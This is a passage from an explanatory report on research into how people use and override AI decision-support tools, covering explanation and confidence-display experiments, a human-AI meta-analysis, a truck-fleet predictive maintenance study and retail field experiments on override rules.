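Gentile, Donmez and Jamieson reported a more encouraging result from a later maintenance experiment in *Human Performance Consequences of Normative and Contrastive Explanations* (2023). The experiment also had 24 participants and used software that diagnosed hydraulic equipment. Participants saw no explanation, an explanation of why the software recommended its answer, or an explanation of why it recommended that answer and why it did not choose another.

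In the pump example, a "why" explanation would point to a vibration pattern typical of a worn bearing. The "why not" part might add that misalignment usually causes strong vibration at twice the shaft speed, which this pump does not have. A technician whose handheld meter shows that vibration would then have a specific reason to doubt the diagnosis.

Gentile reports on his website's *Publications* page that the "why" explanations reduced decision time and workload. Adding the "why not" part also helped participants distinguish correct estimates from incorrect ones.

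Shahab, Destro and Braatz (2025), in *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing*, cite the experiment as evidence that transparency has tangible benefits. (A digital twin is a virtual replica of a physical process.) They mention that explanations made decisions faster and raised trust, and conclude that operators who understand the reasons for a recommendation follow it more confidently and decisively. They leave out the finding that matters most for a plant, which is that explanations made participants better at telling right estimates from wrong ones. Speed and decisiveness don't show that operators are judging recommendations well, since a planner could approve everything quickly without reading it.

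In a follow-up with 24 participants, published in 2025, the same three researchers added counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the tool's answer. One such explanation might be that the tool would have judged the bearing healthy if its vibration had been below 3.2 millimetres per second. According to Gentile, these explanations reduced false alarms and may have saved time and effort, but he advises caution about those savings and calls the overall improvements minor.

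The 2021 and 2023 results could differ because of the "why not" explanations, other changes in the design, or chance, since the experiments were small. Jamieson was an author of all three, so none is an independent replication. According to the University of Toronto's *Human-AI Interaction* page about the project, researchers do not agree on which explanations, if any, help users of these tools.

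Explanations can also lower trust. Shahab and colleagues describe a 2024 thesis by Pedraza on software that diagnosed faults in lithium-ion batteries. Explaining its predictions did not win operators' trust, because they often noticed that the predictions did not match the battery's condition. Shahab and colleagues suggest that the operators may not have known the model's limitations, and that trust might grow with longer use. If the predictions were wrong, though, the operators were right to trust the software less.

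### Explanations that persuade

Larger experiments outside maintenance show how explanations can make people rely on an AI more without helping them judge when to rely on it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people judge whether reviews were positive and answer the law-school admission questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. People did better with the AI's help, but adding explanations to its answer and confidence did not improve their performance further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

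This kind of persuasion can still raise average accuracy. If 80 of 100 maintenance recommendations are sound, a display that makes planners accept more recommendations, sound and unsound alike, will add about four sound repairs for every unsound one. A supplier could then truthfully report that explanations improved decisions, even though planners had become no better at spotting bad recommendations. The supplier would need to report acceptance of sound and unsound recommendations separately to show whether planners had improved at this.

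Most experiments on AI decision support have used feature-based explanations, and *Exploring the impact of explainable AI* (2025) calls the evidence on whether these improve accuracy inconclusive. In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, a study of anomaly diagnosis, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) write that the effects of explanations on performance, trust and workload are not fully understood.

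Explanations may be more useful for teaching. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports an experiment with 628 people. The system predicted what a person would choose, then explained how the AI's choice differed. These explanations improved people's ability to make decisions on their own more than ordinary explanations of the AI's choice did, without making their decisions less accurate.

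This result is relevant to Bainbridge's worry that people who supervise automation lose their skills. If a tool told a new planner why a worn bearing was more likely than the misalignment the planner suspected, the planner might learn to diagnose the next pump without help. But the tool would have to predict the planner's likely mistake, and a plant with few recorded diagnoses may lack the data for that. The experiment also did not follow people over years of work.

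Language models make it easy to generate arguments on both sides. Microsoft's *Contrastive explanations* describes a design that shows one explanation supporting an AI's output and another refuting it. In its example, the output is true and the refutation contains factual errors. A planner shown a fluent but false case against a sound repair might well reject the repair. Microsoft warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with the system's users. *Human-in-the-Loop XAI for Predictive Maintenance* found only limited empirical work on generative AI in maintenance tools, so the field has little such testing to draw on.

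### Showing the tool's confidence

A confidence display shows people how likely the tool is to be right, which should help them decide which recommendations to check. Suppose a tool marks 60 of 100 recommendations as high confidence and 40 as low confidence, and 17 of the 20 unsound recommendations are in the low-confidence group. A planner who spends three minutes on each low-confidence recommendation can find up to 17 errors in two hours, whereas checking all 100 would take five hours. If the tool's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the same two hours would cover only about 8 of the 20 errors.

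In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that showing people the AI's confidence score helped them match their trust to its reliability in each case, but this alone did not make their decisions more accurate. The researchers suggest that people also need knowledge the AI lacks, because a warning that the AI is unsure helps little if the person is equally unsure.

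Maintenance staff often have such knowledge or can get it with a handheld meter, so the display could be more useful to them than to people who have only the screen. But a tool can report high confidence in a wrong recommendation. A loose sensor may produce the same pattern as a failing bearing, and a planner who checks only low-confidence recommendations would miss that error. The experiment by Rajabiyazdi and colleagues cannot show how much a confidence display helps, because all four of its displays included the table of probabilities.

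### Deciding before seeing the advice

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested "cognitive forcing", measures meant to make people think harder about an AI's advice. Their 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals, some with the help of a simulated AI. Depending on the version, participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions with cognitive forcing than when the AI simply displayed its suggestion and an explanation.

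Participants gave the worst ratings to the measures that reduced over-reliance the most. On average, these measures helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than people who do not. A plant that introduced one might therefore get complaints from everyone while mainly helping the engineers who were already careful.

Deciding first can also make people stick to their own mistakes. In Fogliato's experiment, deciding first improved how often people followed the AI but slightly worsened their choice of when to follow it.

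The time this takes is a serious burden for a planner with 200 routine work orders, but much less so for an engineer who reviews alerts. The 1,000 pumps generate about 58 alerts a month, so making a first judgment on each would take about three hours a month at three minutes per alert. These judgments would also give the plant a record of what its staff would have done without the tool.

The laboratory procedure does not transfer directly, because the engineer already knows from the alert that the tool has flagged the pump as abnormal. The plant can hide the diagnosis and the recommended repair until the engineer has looked at the raw readings, but the engineer will still expect to find a fault. Mixing in readings from an equal number of pumps without alerts would remove that clue. This would take another three hours a month and might occasionally reveal a failure that the tool had missed.

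### Whether a person and an AI beat the better of the two

All these aids are based on the assumption that a person should review the AI's answer. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of how often such a combination helps. It covered 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed.

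People with an AI did better than people alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). This figure may be inflated, because the researchers found signs that studies were more likely to be published if the AI had helped. The combination did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.39).

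In experiments where people were better at the task than the AI, the combination of the two outperformed the people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Adding a person when the AI was better reduced performance by 0.54 standard deviations relative to the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People classifying photographs of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which is less than if they had always followed it. The results may differ because people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong, but the meta-analysis did not test this.

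The results also depended on the type of task. Combinations lost 0.27 standard deviations when people chose from a fixed set of options, as a planner does when approving or rejecting a work order, and gained 0.19 when people created something, such as a text or an image. The gain was not significantly different from zero, but the difference between the two types of task was significant. Writing a repair plan with a language model is closer to creation, although Colombatto's participants overlooked missing steps in this kind of work.

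Neither explanations nor confidence displays made a significant difference in the meta-analysis, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to give them less attention. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the meta-analysis compared experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, whereas Bansal's experiment compared displays on the same task. Results also varied greatly between experiments, so explanations could have helped in some and done harm in others without producing a significant average effect.

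The meta-analysis also doesn't justify removing the engineer from a plant whose tool is more accurate on average. Many of the experiments counted all errors equally, but in the pump example a missed failure costs 14 times as much as a needless repair. Vaccaro and colleagues note that a person may be worth including to prevent rare, very costly errors, even where the AI is more accurate overall.

In more than 95% of the human-AI systems studied, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Usually both had worked on the whole problem. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. The average gain in those three was 0.22 standard deviations, but with so few results the true effect could easily be a loss.

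Inspecting flagged pumps, the cheapest policy in the cost model, divides the labour in this way. The software monitors every pump, and a technician examines the few it flags. The policy's advantage depends on the technician inspecting them well, but not on any explanation from the software.

### Aids with support for slow maintenance decisions

When a bearing will last for weeks, staff have time to use any of these aids, so the choice depends more on the evidence and on what staff will tolerate. Having engineers decide before they see the tool's advice has the best support as a way to stop them from accepting wrong advice, although the evidence comes from people choosing ingredients rather than maintaining machines. It makes most sense for expensive repairs and shutdowns, where a mistake costs far more than a few minutes of an engineer's time.

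"Why not" explanations had a positive result in a maintenance task with 24 participants, but that sample is too small to justify buying a new system for them. A plant whose software already offers them could test them on old cases with known outcomes, including enough wrong recommendations to see whether the explanations help engineers reject more of the wrong ones. There is weaker evidence that feature weights improve decisions, but a technician can still use them to choose which sensor to check first. A planner can use confidence scores to choose which orders to examine, provided the plant has compared past scores with what technicians found when they opened the machines.

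None of the maintenance experiments let participants leave the screen and take a new measurement. A new measurement can reveal a loose sensor that would probably not show up in an explanation calculated from that sensor's readings.

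## Records from a truck fleet before and after a prediction tool

Records from a working fleet can show how experienced staff treat a tool's warnings over many months when real breakdowns cost money, which laboratory experiments can't. Harris and Yellen (2024), in *Decision-Making with Machine Prediction*, used such records to study several hundred technicians who maintain one company's heavy trucks. In March 2020 the company, which makes consumer goods and distributes them across the United States, bought a tool that predicts engine breakdowns. The data end in November 2022, so they describe an older tool and a fleet during the pandemic. Harris (2025) still lists the study as a working paper on his CV.

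### The tool and the data

Each technician looks after 30 to 60 trucks. A truck typically sends about 4,000 sensor measurements and 10 fault codes a day. Its onboard computer generates the codes by fixed rules, for example when the air entering the turbocharger is too hot. Each technician so receives 300 to 600 codes a day, and technicians told the researchers that a very high share of these are false alarms.

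The tool used the same measurements and codes, and sent an alert when it predicted a high risk that a component would fail. Managers labelled each type of alert as high severity (such as cylinder head failure) or medium severity (such as a coolant leak). The tool sent no alerts in about 60% of truck-months. Its output was a much shorter version of information technicians already had. It didn't recommend actions or account for repair costs, so technicians still had to decide whether the risk justified a repair.

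Harris and Yellen compared the six months before the purchase with a 20-month period that began a year after it. There is a gap because the company normally keeps only about six months of sensor data, and its software supplier could restore just one older batch. The earlier period covers 4,406 truck-weeks and the later one 16,925. The records for each truck-week include sensor readings, fault codes, repairs and breakdowns, and those from the later period also include the alerts. Harris and Yellen left out scheduled maintenance because technicians do not choose when to do it.

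### How technicians responded to alerts

A rise in repairs after an alert does not prove that the alert caused the rise, since technicians may have noticed the same warning signs in the raw data. Harris and Yellen therefore trained a model to reproduce the tool's alerts from the sensor data. They applied it to records from before the company owned the tool to see when the tool would have sent alerts.

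Before technicians had the tool, they were 8.3 percentage points more likely to repair an engine in a week when it would have sent a high-severity alert than in the previous week. Once they had the tool, the increase was 26.3 points. The 18-point difference is the estimated effect of the alert itself, which is large given that technicians repaired an engine in only 10.5% of all truck-weeks.

This comparison mattered even more for medium-severity alerts. Repairs rose by 13.5 points in the week of such an alert, but when the researchers accounted for how technicians had behaved without the tool, they estimated its effect at only about 5 points. If the records had begun on the day of the purchase, the researchers would have credited the tool with repairs that technicians would have done anyway.

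Technicians still repaired the engine in only 36.6% of the weeks with a high-severity alert. They may have overlooked or misunderstood some alerts, but many did not justify a repair. High-severity alerts occurred in 21.4% of the weeks with a breakdown and in 2.3% of the weeks without one. Since engines broke down in about 1.5% of truck-weeks, roughly one alert in eight came in a week with a breakdown. The true risk was somewhat higher, because some repairs prevented the breakdown that the alert predicted. A technician with no free repair bay or spare part could reasonably leave a truck with an alert on the road.

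### Why the totals hardly moved

The company bought the tool to help technicians recognise a high risk of breakdown, but breakdowns rose from 1.4% of truck-weeks before the purchase to 1.7% afterwards, while repairs fell from 10.8% to 10.5%. Neither change was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the change in breakdowns runs from a fall of 0.1 percentage points to a rise of 0.7, so the raw figures are compatible with anything from a slight decrease to a 50% increase.

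The pandemic had changed the conditions in which technicians worked. The average repair cost about a fifth more in labour and materials, and workshops had about 12% more open jobs per truck. When repairs become more expensive, a sensible technician does fewer of them and accepts more breakdowns. The tool could therefore have improved decisions while higher costs hid the benefit, and a manager who had only the before-and-after totals might well cancel the contract.

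### Separating beliefs from costs

A technician who sees a worrying temperature reading and leaves the truck alone may think a breakdown is unlikely, or she may think it quite likely but have no room in the workshop. To measure how the tool affected technicians' judgement, Harris and Yellen had to tell these explanations apart. They used a model of the technician's decision, which works roughly as follows.

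1. As with the pumps, the technician repairs the engine if the risk she perceives is above a threshold, here the cost of a repair divided by the cost of a breakdown.
2. Compare trucks with similar readings in busy and quiet workshops. A full workshop makes a repair more costly but does not make an engine more likely to fail, so a difference in repair rates reveals the effect of costs.
3. Compare trucks with different readings in equally busy workshops. A difference here reveals which readings technicians consider dangerous.
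4. These comparisons show how technicians rank trucks by risk, but not what probabilities they have in mind. To get probabilities, the researchers assume that technicians are right about the average risk and believe that at least one condition of a truck carries no risk.
5. Allow for the future. A repair this week makes one next week less likely, so the threshold also depends on what the technician expects later.
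6. Estimate beliefs and costs separately for the periods before and after the purchase.

The method yields beliefs only in the sense of what technicians' decisions imply. Nobody asked them how risky they thought a truck was.

The separation works only if technicians have no private information about the risk of a breakdown. Harris and Yellen consider this plausible because they had all the sensor data and fault codes that technicians could see. But a technician can also hear an engine knock or talk to the driver. If technicians relied on such clues before they had the tool, the model would count the resulting repairs as unexplained differences in cost, and the technicians' earlier judgement would look worse than it was.

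The model allows for private information about costs, such as a missing part. In the later period, these unexplained costs varied 42% more than before. Harris and Yellen attribute this to the pandemic, which made parts harder to get. Some of the variation could also come from technicians acting on what they saw and heard.

Busyness must also affect costs without affecting perceived risk. This may not hold in a hectic delivery season if technicians expect hard-driven engines to fail, although the sensors record much of how each truck is used. Finally, a repair must return the engine to a fresh state, but a real repair may miss the fault or introduce a new one.

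### Better predictions and fewer mistakes

Harris and Yellen then checked the estimated beliefs against actual breakdowns. This was a real test of the model because the only breakdown data they had used to estimate the beliefs was the average rate. They used the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a technician's beliefs assign a higher risk to a randomly chosen truck-week with a breakdown than to a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect foresight gives 1.

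The AUC was 0.598 without the tool and 0.704 with it, so technicians went from ranking about 60 of every 100 such pairs correctly to about 70. A machine-learning model trained on the same data reached 0.779. Most of what causes a breakdown in a given week may not be visible in the data, in which case technicians could not have reached an AUC close to 1.

To put a value on the improvement, the researchers simulated 500,000 truck-years for each of three technicians. The first had the beliefs from before the purchase, the second had the beliefs from afterwards, and the third was an ideal technician who knew each truck's risk as well as the data allowed. All three faced the repair costs of the earlier period, which removed the pandemic's effect on costs.

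| | Without the tool | With the tool | Ideal technician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in ranking risks (AUC) | 0.598 | 0.704 | 0.779 |
| Truck-weeks with a wrong decision | 4.3% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Cost above the ideal, per truck per year | $283 | $43 | $0 |

The tool saved $240 per truck per year, or 85% of the $283 that better decisions could have saved, but closed only 59% of the gap in AUC. The two percentages differ because many of the remaining mistakes involved trucks close to the threshold, where repairing and waiting cost about the same.

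The $240 saving is based on a breakdown cost of $5,000. The company's staff considered a cost of $5,000 to $10,000 reasonable, including the cost of late deliveries and annoyed drivers, and at $10,000 the saving doubles to $480. The published range of $240 to $480 therefore reflects uncertainty about the cost of a breakdown, and the paper gives no margin of error for the savings.

For about 700 trucks, the saving would be between $168,000 and $336,000 a year before paying for the tool, whose price the paper does not give. CCJ's *Fragmented systems block fleets from predictive maintenance* reports that Motive, which sells fleet software, estimates maintenance at more than $16,000 per heavy truck per year. The saving per truck is only 1.5% to 3% of that, although Motive's figure is more recent and covers all repairs, not only engine repairs.

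### Why silence was worth more than alerts

With the tool, the simulated technician saved about $300 per truck each year by doing fewer repairs, but lost about $60 more to breakdowns. At $5,000 per breakdown, the extra $60 equals roughly one more breakdown a year for every 80 trucks.

Without the tool, technicians overestimated the risk of a breakdown by at least 10 percentage points in 2.2% of truck-weeks. Someone in charge of 45 trucks would make an error of this size about once a week, and some of these errors would lead to an expensive repair on an engine that was unlikely to fail. With the tool, such repairs almost disappeared. Harris and Yellen suggest that when a truck's fault codes looked alarming but the tool had sent no alert, technicians felt able to leave the engine alone.

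This is reliance on the tool's silence, and here it helped. In the laboratory, students stopped using accurate all-clear signals when too many of the warnings were false. The technicians apparently kept relying on silence even though most of their alerts came in weeks without a breakdown. They may have been comparing the tool with the fault codes, which were far worse.

An average truck has about a 1.5% chance of breaking down in a given week, and about a 1.2% chance if there is no high-severity alert. This difference would rarely change a decision, because the estimated threshold for a repair averaged about 9% before the purchase and 12% afterwards, though it varied widely with costs. The absence of an alert is useful when a technician has another reason to suspect a fault, but it doesn't rule out a breakdown. Nearly four in five breakdowns came in weeks without a high-severity alert.

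The result does not support cancelling routine inspections, because the fleet had scheduled maintenance as well as the tool, and the study is about extra repairs that technicians chose to do.

The study also cannot show directly that technicians used the lack of an alert in this way. They might have learned from months of alerts which fault codes to take seriously, and then ignored the others without looking at the tool. In an appendix, Harris and Yellen suggest another possibility, that a technician who used to repair too much for fear of blame might relax because the lack of an alert gives her an excuse if the truck breaks down. Her decisions would follow the alerts more closely, which could appear in the model as a better understanding of risk. The company would save money either way, but if she had only relaxed, it would depend on the tool staying accurate, because she would have learned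 nothing that helped her notice its errors.

### How much the comparison can prove

The 18-point response to alerts is the firmest result because it relies on few assumptions about what technicians believe and compares their reactions to the same patterns in the data with and without the tool. The savings are much less certain because nobody observed them. The fleet had about as many repairs as before, at higher prices, and the $240 saving comes only from a simulation of what would have happened at the old prices. Besides money, the simulated repair costs include inconveniences that the researchers inferred from technicians' decisions.

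The company did not choose at random which technicians got the tool, and the study has no comparison fleet without it. The model adjusts for changes in costs, but it counts every improvement in judgement between early 2020 and the later period as an effect of the tool. Technicians gained at least a year of experience in that time, and some may have left while others may have had training.

The small amount of early data is another weakness. The 4,406 truck-weeks before the purchase contain only about 475 repairs, from which the researchers estimated how technicians interpreted 20 variables. Estimates from so few repairs are noisy, and the noise makes the technicians' beliefs look less predictive than they were. The later period has almost four times as much data, so the beliefs estimated from it would look better even if technicians had not changed. This could explain part of the rise from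 0.598 to 0.704.

An earlier version of the work, a chapter Yellen wrote with Harris in *Essays in Industrial Organization and Labor Economics*, used a neural network to estimate technicians' beliefs. It found that the tool closed 79% of the gap between actual and optimal costs, and it also attributed the whole gain to lower repair costs. The result therefore doesn't seem to depend on one way of modelling beliefs, but both versions study the same fleet and could share the same errors.

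Other fleets might gain less. This company's technicians received many fault codes, most of them false alarms, so they had many needless repairs to avoid. A plant whose staff rarely open a healthy pump would have few such repairs to avoid, so its benefit would have to come from catching more failures.

### Claims from other fleets

More recent before-and-after reports come from the trade press and contain much less detail. Transport Topics' *AI Provides a Predictive Edge for Fleet Maintenance* reports that predictive tools at the American carrier Knight-Swift prevent up to 15 tows a month. According to PYMNTS's *AI Targets Trucking’s $15 Billion Breakdown Problem*, connected systems from Volvo and Mack cut breakdown diagnosis time by 70% and repair time by 25%.

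"Up to 15" describes the best month, not a typical one. The carrier also can't observe prevented tows, so to estimate how many the tool prevented, it would have to know how many similar trucks broke down when nobody acted.

Counting prevented breakdowns can also miss the main benefit. The tool that Harris and Yellen studied would have failed by that measure, since its simulated users had slightly more breakdowns. A carrier that reports only prevented tows would also look better if it repaired every truck at the slightest sign of trouble. Faster diagnosis and repair are useful too, but they don't show that a repair was necessary.

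### Planning the comparison before buying

A company that has not yet started using its tool can collect better evidence than Harris and Yellen had. It could run the tool for several months with the alerts hidden from technicians and record how they respond to the same signs without help, which the researchers had to reconstruct from old data. This would withhold true warnings, so the company should leave out any equipment whose failure could injure people.

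It could then switch the alerts on in some workshops before others, choosing the order at random. A parts shortage would affect both groups, so it would no longer hide the tool's effect or be mistaken for it. Choosing individual trucks at random would work less well because trucks share technicians and repair bays, so repairing a truck with an alert may delay work on one without. Raji and Liu (2025) analyse this kind of problem in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. They show that when people use a predictive aid, their decision about one case can depend on the others they handle, which violates an assumption behind the usual estimates of an aid's effect.

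## Field experiments on letting staff override the tool

The technicians in the truck fleet could ignore any alert, so their records cannot show whether the company would have gained by limiting that freedom. Three field experiments in retail tested rules for human intervention more directly. In each, a company applied different rules to randomly chosen stores, products or workers during normal business, so changes in prices or demand should have affected every group alike. None involved maintenance, although two were at spare parts sellers.

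### Why useful knowledge can still make a forecast worse

Staff who override a tool add information the tool lacks, but they also add bias (a tendency to err in one direction) and noise (errors that vary from case to case). In an appendix to *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele give a formula that separates these effects when people adjust a numerical forecast.

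Suppose a tool's estimates of how long bearings will last have errors with a standard deviation of 10 days, which is a variance of 100. An engineer adjusts the estimates by amounts with a standard deviation of 8 days, a variance of 64. The errors in the adjusted estimates then have a variance of:

100 + 64 + 2 × covariance

The covariance between the engineer's adjustments and the tool's errors is negative if the engineer tends to shorten estimates that are too long and lengthen those that are too short. The adjustments reduce the variance only if this covariance is below −32, which means a correlation below −0.4.

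If the correlation is −0.3, the engineer has information the tool lacks, but the variance still rises from 100 to 116. Halving every adjustment would reduce the variance to 92. So an engineer with useful information can still do harm by overreacting to it.

An engineer can also improve a forecast without knowing anything about the particular pump. If the tool's estimates are always five days too long, subtracting five days from each one helps, but the supplier could make the same correction in the software. Kesavan and colleagues therefore warn that more accurate forecasts don't prove that staff have private information.

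Sales planners often adjust forecasts, and several studies have measured whether their changes help. *Light-touch forecasting* examined more than 3.5 million forecasting decisions and found that planners usually moved a forecast in the right direction. They judged the size of downward changes well, but not that of upward changes. *Forecast value added in demand planning*, by Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies and found that adjustments typically reduced bias and error for only just over half of the products. KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI* describes a study of 30 million forecasts for a European grocery retailer, which found that planners' changes did not improve accuracy on average.

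These studies measure accuracy, but a company deciding who may override a tool also needs to know how much money the overrides make or lose.

### Keeping products that the tool would remove

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, measured how overrides affected profit at an American car-parts retailer. The retailer's tool used local car registrations, weather and sales histories to flag poorly selling parts for removal from particular stores. The company's buyers, or merchants, could keep a flagged part on the shelf, and did so more than half the time, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*

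The buyers made their decisions as usual, but for each part the company followed the tool instead in about 15% of stores, chosen at random. The trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products. When a store removes a part, nobody can see how many it would have sold, but in this trial other stores went on selling the same part.

The buyers' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall because most of the parts had established or declining sales, and overrides lowered profitability for those parts. For parts new to the market, overrides raised profitability by more than 23%.

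The researchers think buyers did well with new parts because the tool had no sales history for those parts. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually goes to a dealer for repairs, and the dealer gets parts directly from the manufacturer. An independent retailer therefore sees little of the early demand, but its buyers can ask suppliers about it. In interviews, the researchers learned that such conversations happen all the time. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because it did not vary which buyers talked to suppliers.

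If the explanation is right, the average loss does not justify banning all overrides. The company could let buyers override the tool only for new parts. The trial tested only overrides that kept parts the tool recommended removing, so it can't show whether buyers would also do well at removing parts the tool recommended keeping.

### Changing what the tool is told

Staff can also correct a tool's inputs instead of overriding its recommendation. For example, an engineer could enter that a valve is half closed rather than cancel a pump's repair order. The software would then recalculate the pump's risk and might cancel the order itself.

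Kesavan and Kushwaha's second experiment, with Steele, tested letting merchants adjust an algorithm's inputs at a spare-parts chain. The chain may have been the same retailer as in the first experiment, since George Mason University mentioned plans for further experiments there. The algorithm used demand forecasts to decide how to stock the stores. For some products the company used the automatic forecast, and for others it let merchants adjust the forecast before the algorithm ran. The merchants' adjustments raised profits by an average of 4.92% compared with automation alone, according to *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*.

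Kesavan and colleagues studied 24 merchants and 17,476 products, 521 of them new to the market. Noise in the merchants' adjustments added about 2,360 to the variance of the forecast errors, but the information in them removed about 4,130, and the bias barely changed. The adjustments cut the average squared error by about 60% for new products and made almost no difference for established ones.

More accurate forecasts did not always bring more profit. The profit gain was larger for parts from large suppliers than for those from small ones, although the adjustments did not measurably improve the forecasts for either group. An error costs more on some products than on others, so a merchant can raise profits by forecasting a few expensive parts more accurately, even if the average error hardly changes.

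The top tenth of products by the previous year's gross margin (units sold times profit per unit) accounted for about two thirds of the total gain from adjustments, and the top fifth for almost all of it. In two of the lower tenths, adjustments clearly reduced profits. Yet merchants adjusted the forecasts for about 79% of low-margin established products, compared with 82% of high-margin ones. By the researchers' figures, adjusting only the top three tenths would have earned slightly more than adjusting everything, with far less work.

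The gain of 4.92% and the earlier loss of 5.77% don't show that staff should correct a tool's inputs instead of its outputs, because neither experiment compared the two kinds of change. The second experiment also covered a wider set of stocking decisions than the first, which covered only parts that its tool recommended removing, and the two tools may have differed in quality.

Plants still have practical reasons to prefer input corrections. If an engineer enters that a pump will run at a higher load next month, the software can use this in every later estimate for that pump. A cancelled order affects only one job, and the record may not include the engineer's reason. Another option is to let the algorithm learn from people's judgements, which *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* found more accurate than letting people adjust its forecasts directly.

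However, a wrong input also affects every later estimate. An engineer who wants to avoid a repair might enter a lighter load than the pump will really carry, and the resulting recommendation would look like the tool's own. The software may also have no field for something the engineer has noticed, such as an unusual smell near the motor, in which case engineers would still need the right to override the recommendation itself.

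### Two overrides per machine

Merchants who adjust four fifths of their products, including many where it does no good, might do better with a limit on how many they can adjust. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, tested such a limit at a Chinese retailer that uses an AI system to manage restocking and sells about 4,000 products through more than 59,000 vending machines. They randomly assigned 553 workers to one of three rules: no overrides, unlimited overrides, or at most two downward overrides per machine, meaning changes that reduced the quantity of a product.

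Letting staff override the tool freely reduced inventory by 1.95% but also reduced sales by 1.19%. Limiting their overrides reduced inventory by 1.28%, and the researchers found no harm to sales.

Cutting inventory releases money only once, whereas a company can lose sales every month. Suppose a machine holds stock worth 10,000 yuan and sells goods worth 20,000 yuan a month. Free overrides would release 195 yuan from stock once but lose 238 yuan in sales every month. The limit would release 128 yuan without that loss.

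Zhao and colleagues call their explanation selective filtering. A worker who can reduce any quantity may do so on a vague feeling that a drink isn't selling. With only two overrides, the worker has to save them for the products they know most about, such as a drink that office staff stopped buying when a café opened downstairs.

The results suggest that workers chose their overrides better under the limit, rather than only making fewer. Making fewer overrides could also have protected sales, but on its own it should have shrunk the inventory reduction and the sales loss by about the same proportion. The inventory reduction was about two thirds as large as with free overrides, so one would expect a sales loss of about 0.8%. The researchers found no loss, although they could have missed a small one.

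The researchers also estimated local average treatment effects, which here are the effects of overrides that workers made only because their assigned rule allowed them. These estimates supported the explanation that workers with a limit were better at choosing which products to override. The estimates don't show how workers reasoned, and the limit may also have made workers spend more time on each choice.

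The gains were largest for experienced workers, for products with high incentives and for products whose sales were still growing. The researchers then simulated a policy that adapted the rules to each case, and estimated that it would raise the probability of a sale by a further 9.1%. They did not try this policy on real workers. The paper appeared in July 2026, and Han lists it as under peer review.

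A company can also restrict overrides by their expected quality instead of their number. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues studied the online retailer Zalando, where algorithms set most prices and managers can change them. In the first of their two experiments, described in *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing*, Zalando blocked managers' price changes on products where a profit-margin forecast predicted the changes would do badly. This rule doesn't depend on managers recognising their own weak decisions, but the company needs enough past overrides with known results to make the forecast.

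The table compares the rules in the three main experiments.

| Experiment | Who may change what | How often | Measured outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kesavan and Kushwaha | Merchants may keep a part that the tool would remove | They rejected more than half of the removals | Profitability 5.77% lower than under the tool alone |
| Kesavan and colleagues | Merchants may change the demand forecast used by the stocking algorithm | They changed about 80% of forecasts for established parts | Profit 4.92% higher than under automation alone |
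| Zhao and colleagues, free overrides | Workers may override the restocking system | Without limit | Inventory down 1.95%, sales down 1.19% |
| Zhao and colleagues, limited overrides | Workers may reduce the system's quantities | At most two per machine | Inventory down 1.28%, no harm to sales found |

In all three experiments, people added the most value for products that were new or still growing. The closest equivalent in a plant is newly installed equipment, for which the tool has few recorded failures. An engineer who phones the manufacturer of a new pump might learn of an early bearing problem at other sites before the tool has any data on it. But the engineer may also have little experience with the pump, so plants should test whether the pattern holds for new equipment before they write rules based on it.

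### A prevented failure leaves no proof

A vending worker who returns to a machine can see which products ran out and which didn't. An empty slot doesn't show how many more drinks the machine would have sold, but within days the worker knows roughly how well the stocking choices worked, and a mistake loses a few sales. With so many machines, the company soon has thousands of these results.

Equipment failures are rare and expensive, and once staff repair a machine that was predicted to fail, they can't tell whether it would have failed without the repair. Sales planners don't have this problem, because they can compare both the original forecast and the adjusted one with what customers bought.

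A plant therefore learns most from the recommendations its staff reject, which are not a representative sample. Suppose the tool recommends repairs to 100 pumps, 15 of which would otherwise fail, and nobody can inspect them first. Engineers repair 60 and leave the 40 they consider safest running. Two of those 40 fail, so the tool appears to have been right about only 5% of pumps. But 13 of the 60 repaired pumps, or about 22%, would also have failed, which the plant can't know because the repairs prevented those failures.

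The same records make it hard to judge the engineers. In the cost model, each needless repair they avoid saves 2,000 euros and each failure they allow costs 28,000. With 2 failures among the 40 pumps, the overrides save 76,000 euros and lose 56,000, for a gain of 20,000. With 3 failures, they lose 10,000 overall. If the true risk for these pumps is 5%, the overrides save money on average, but there is about a one-in-three chance of at least 3 failures. Overrides lose money on average if the true risk is 10%, but there is about a 22% chance that at most 2 pumps fail and the engineers look successful.

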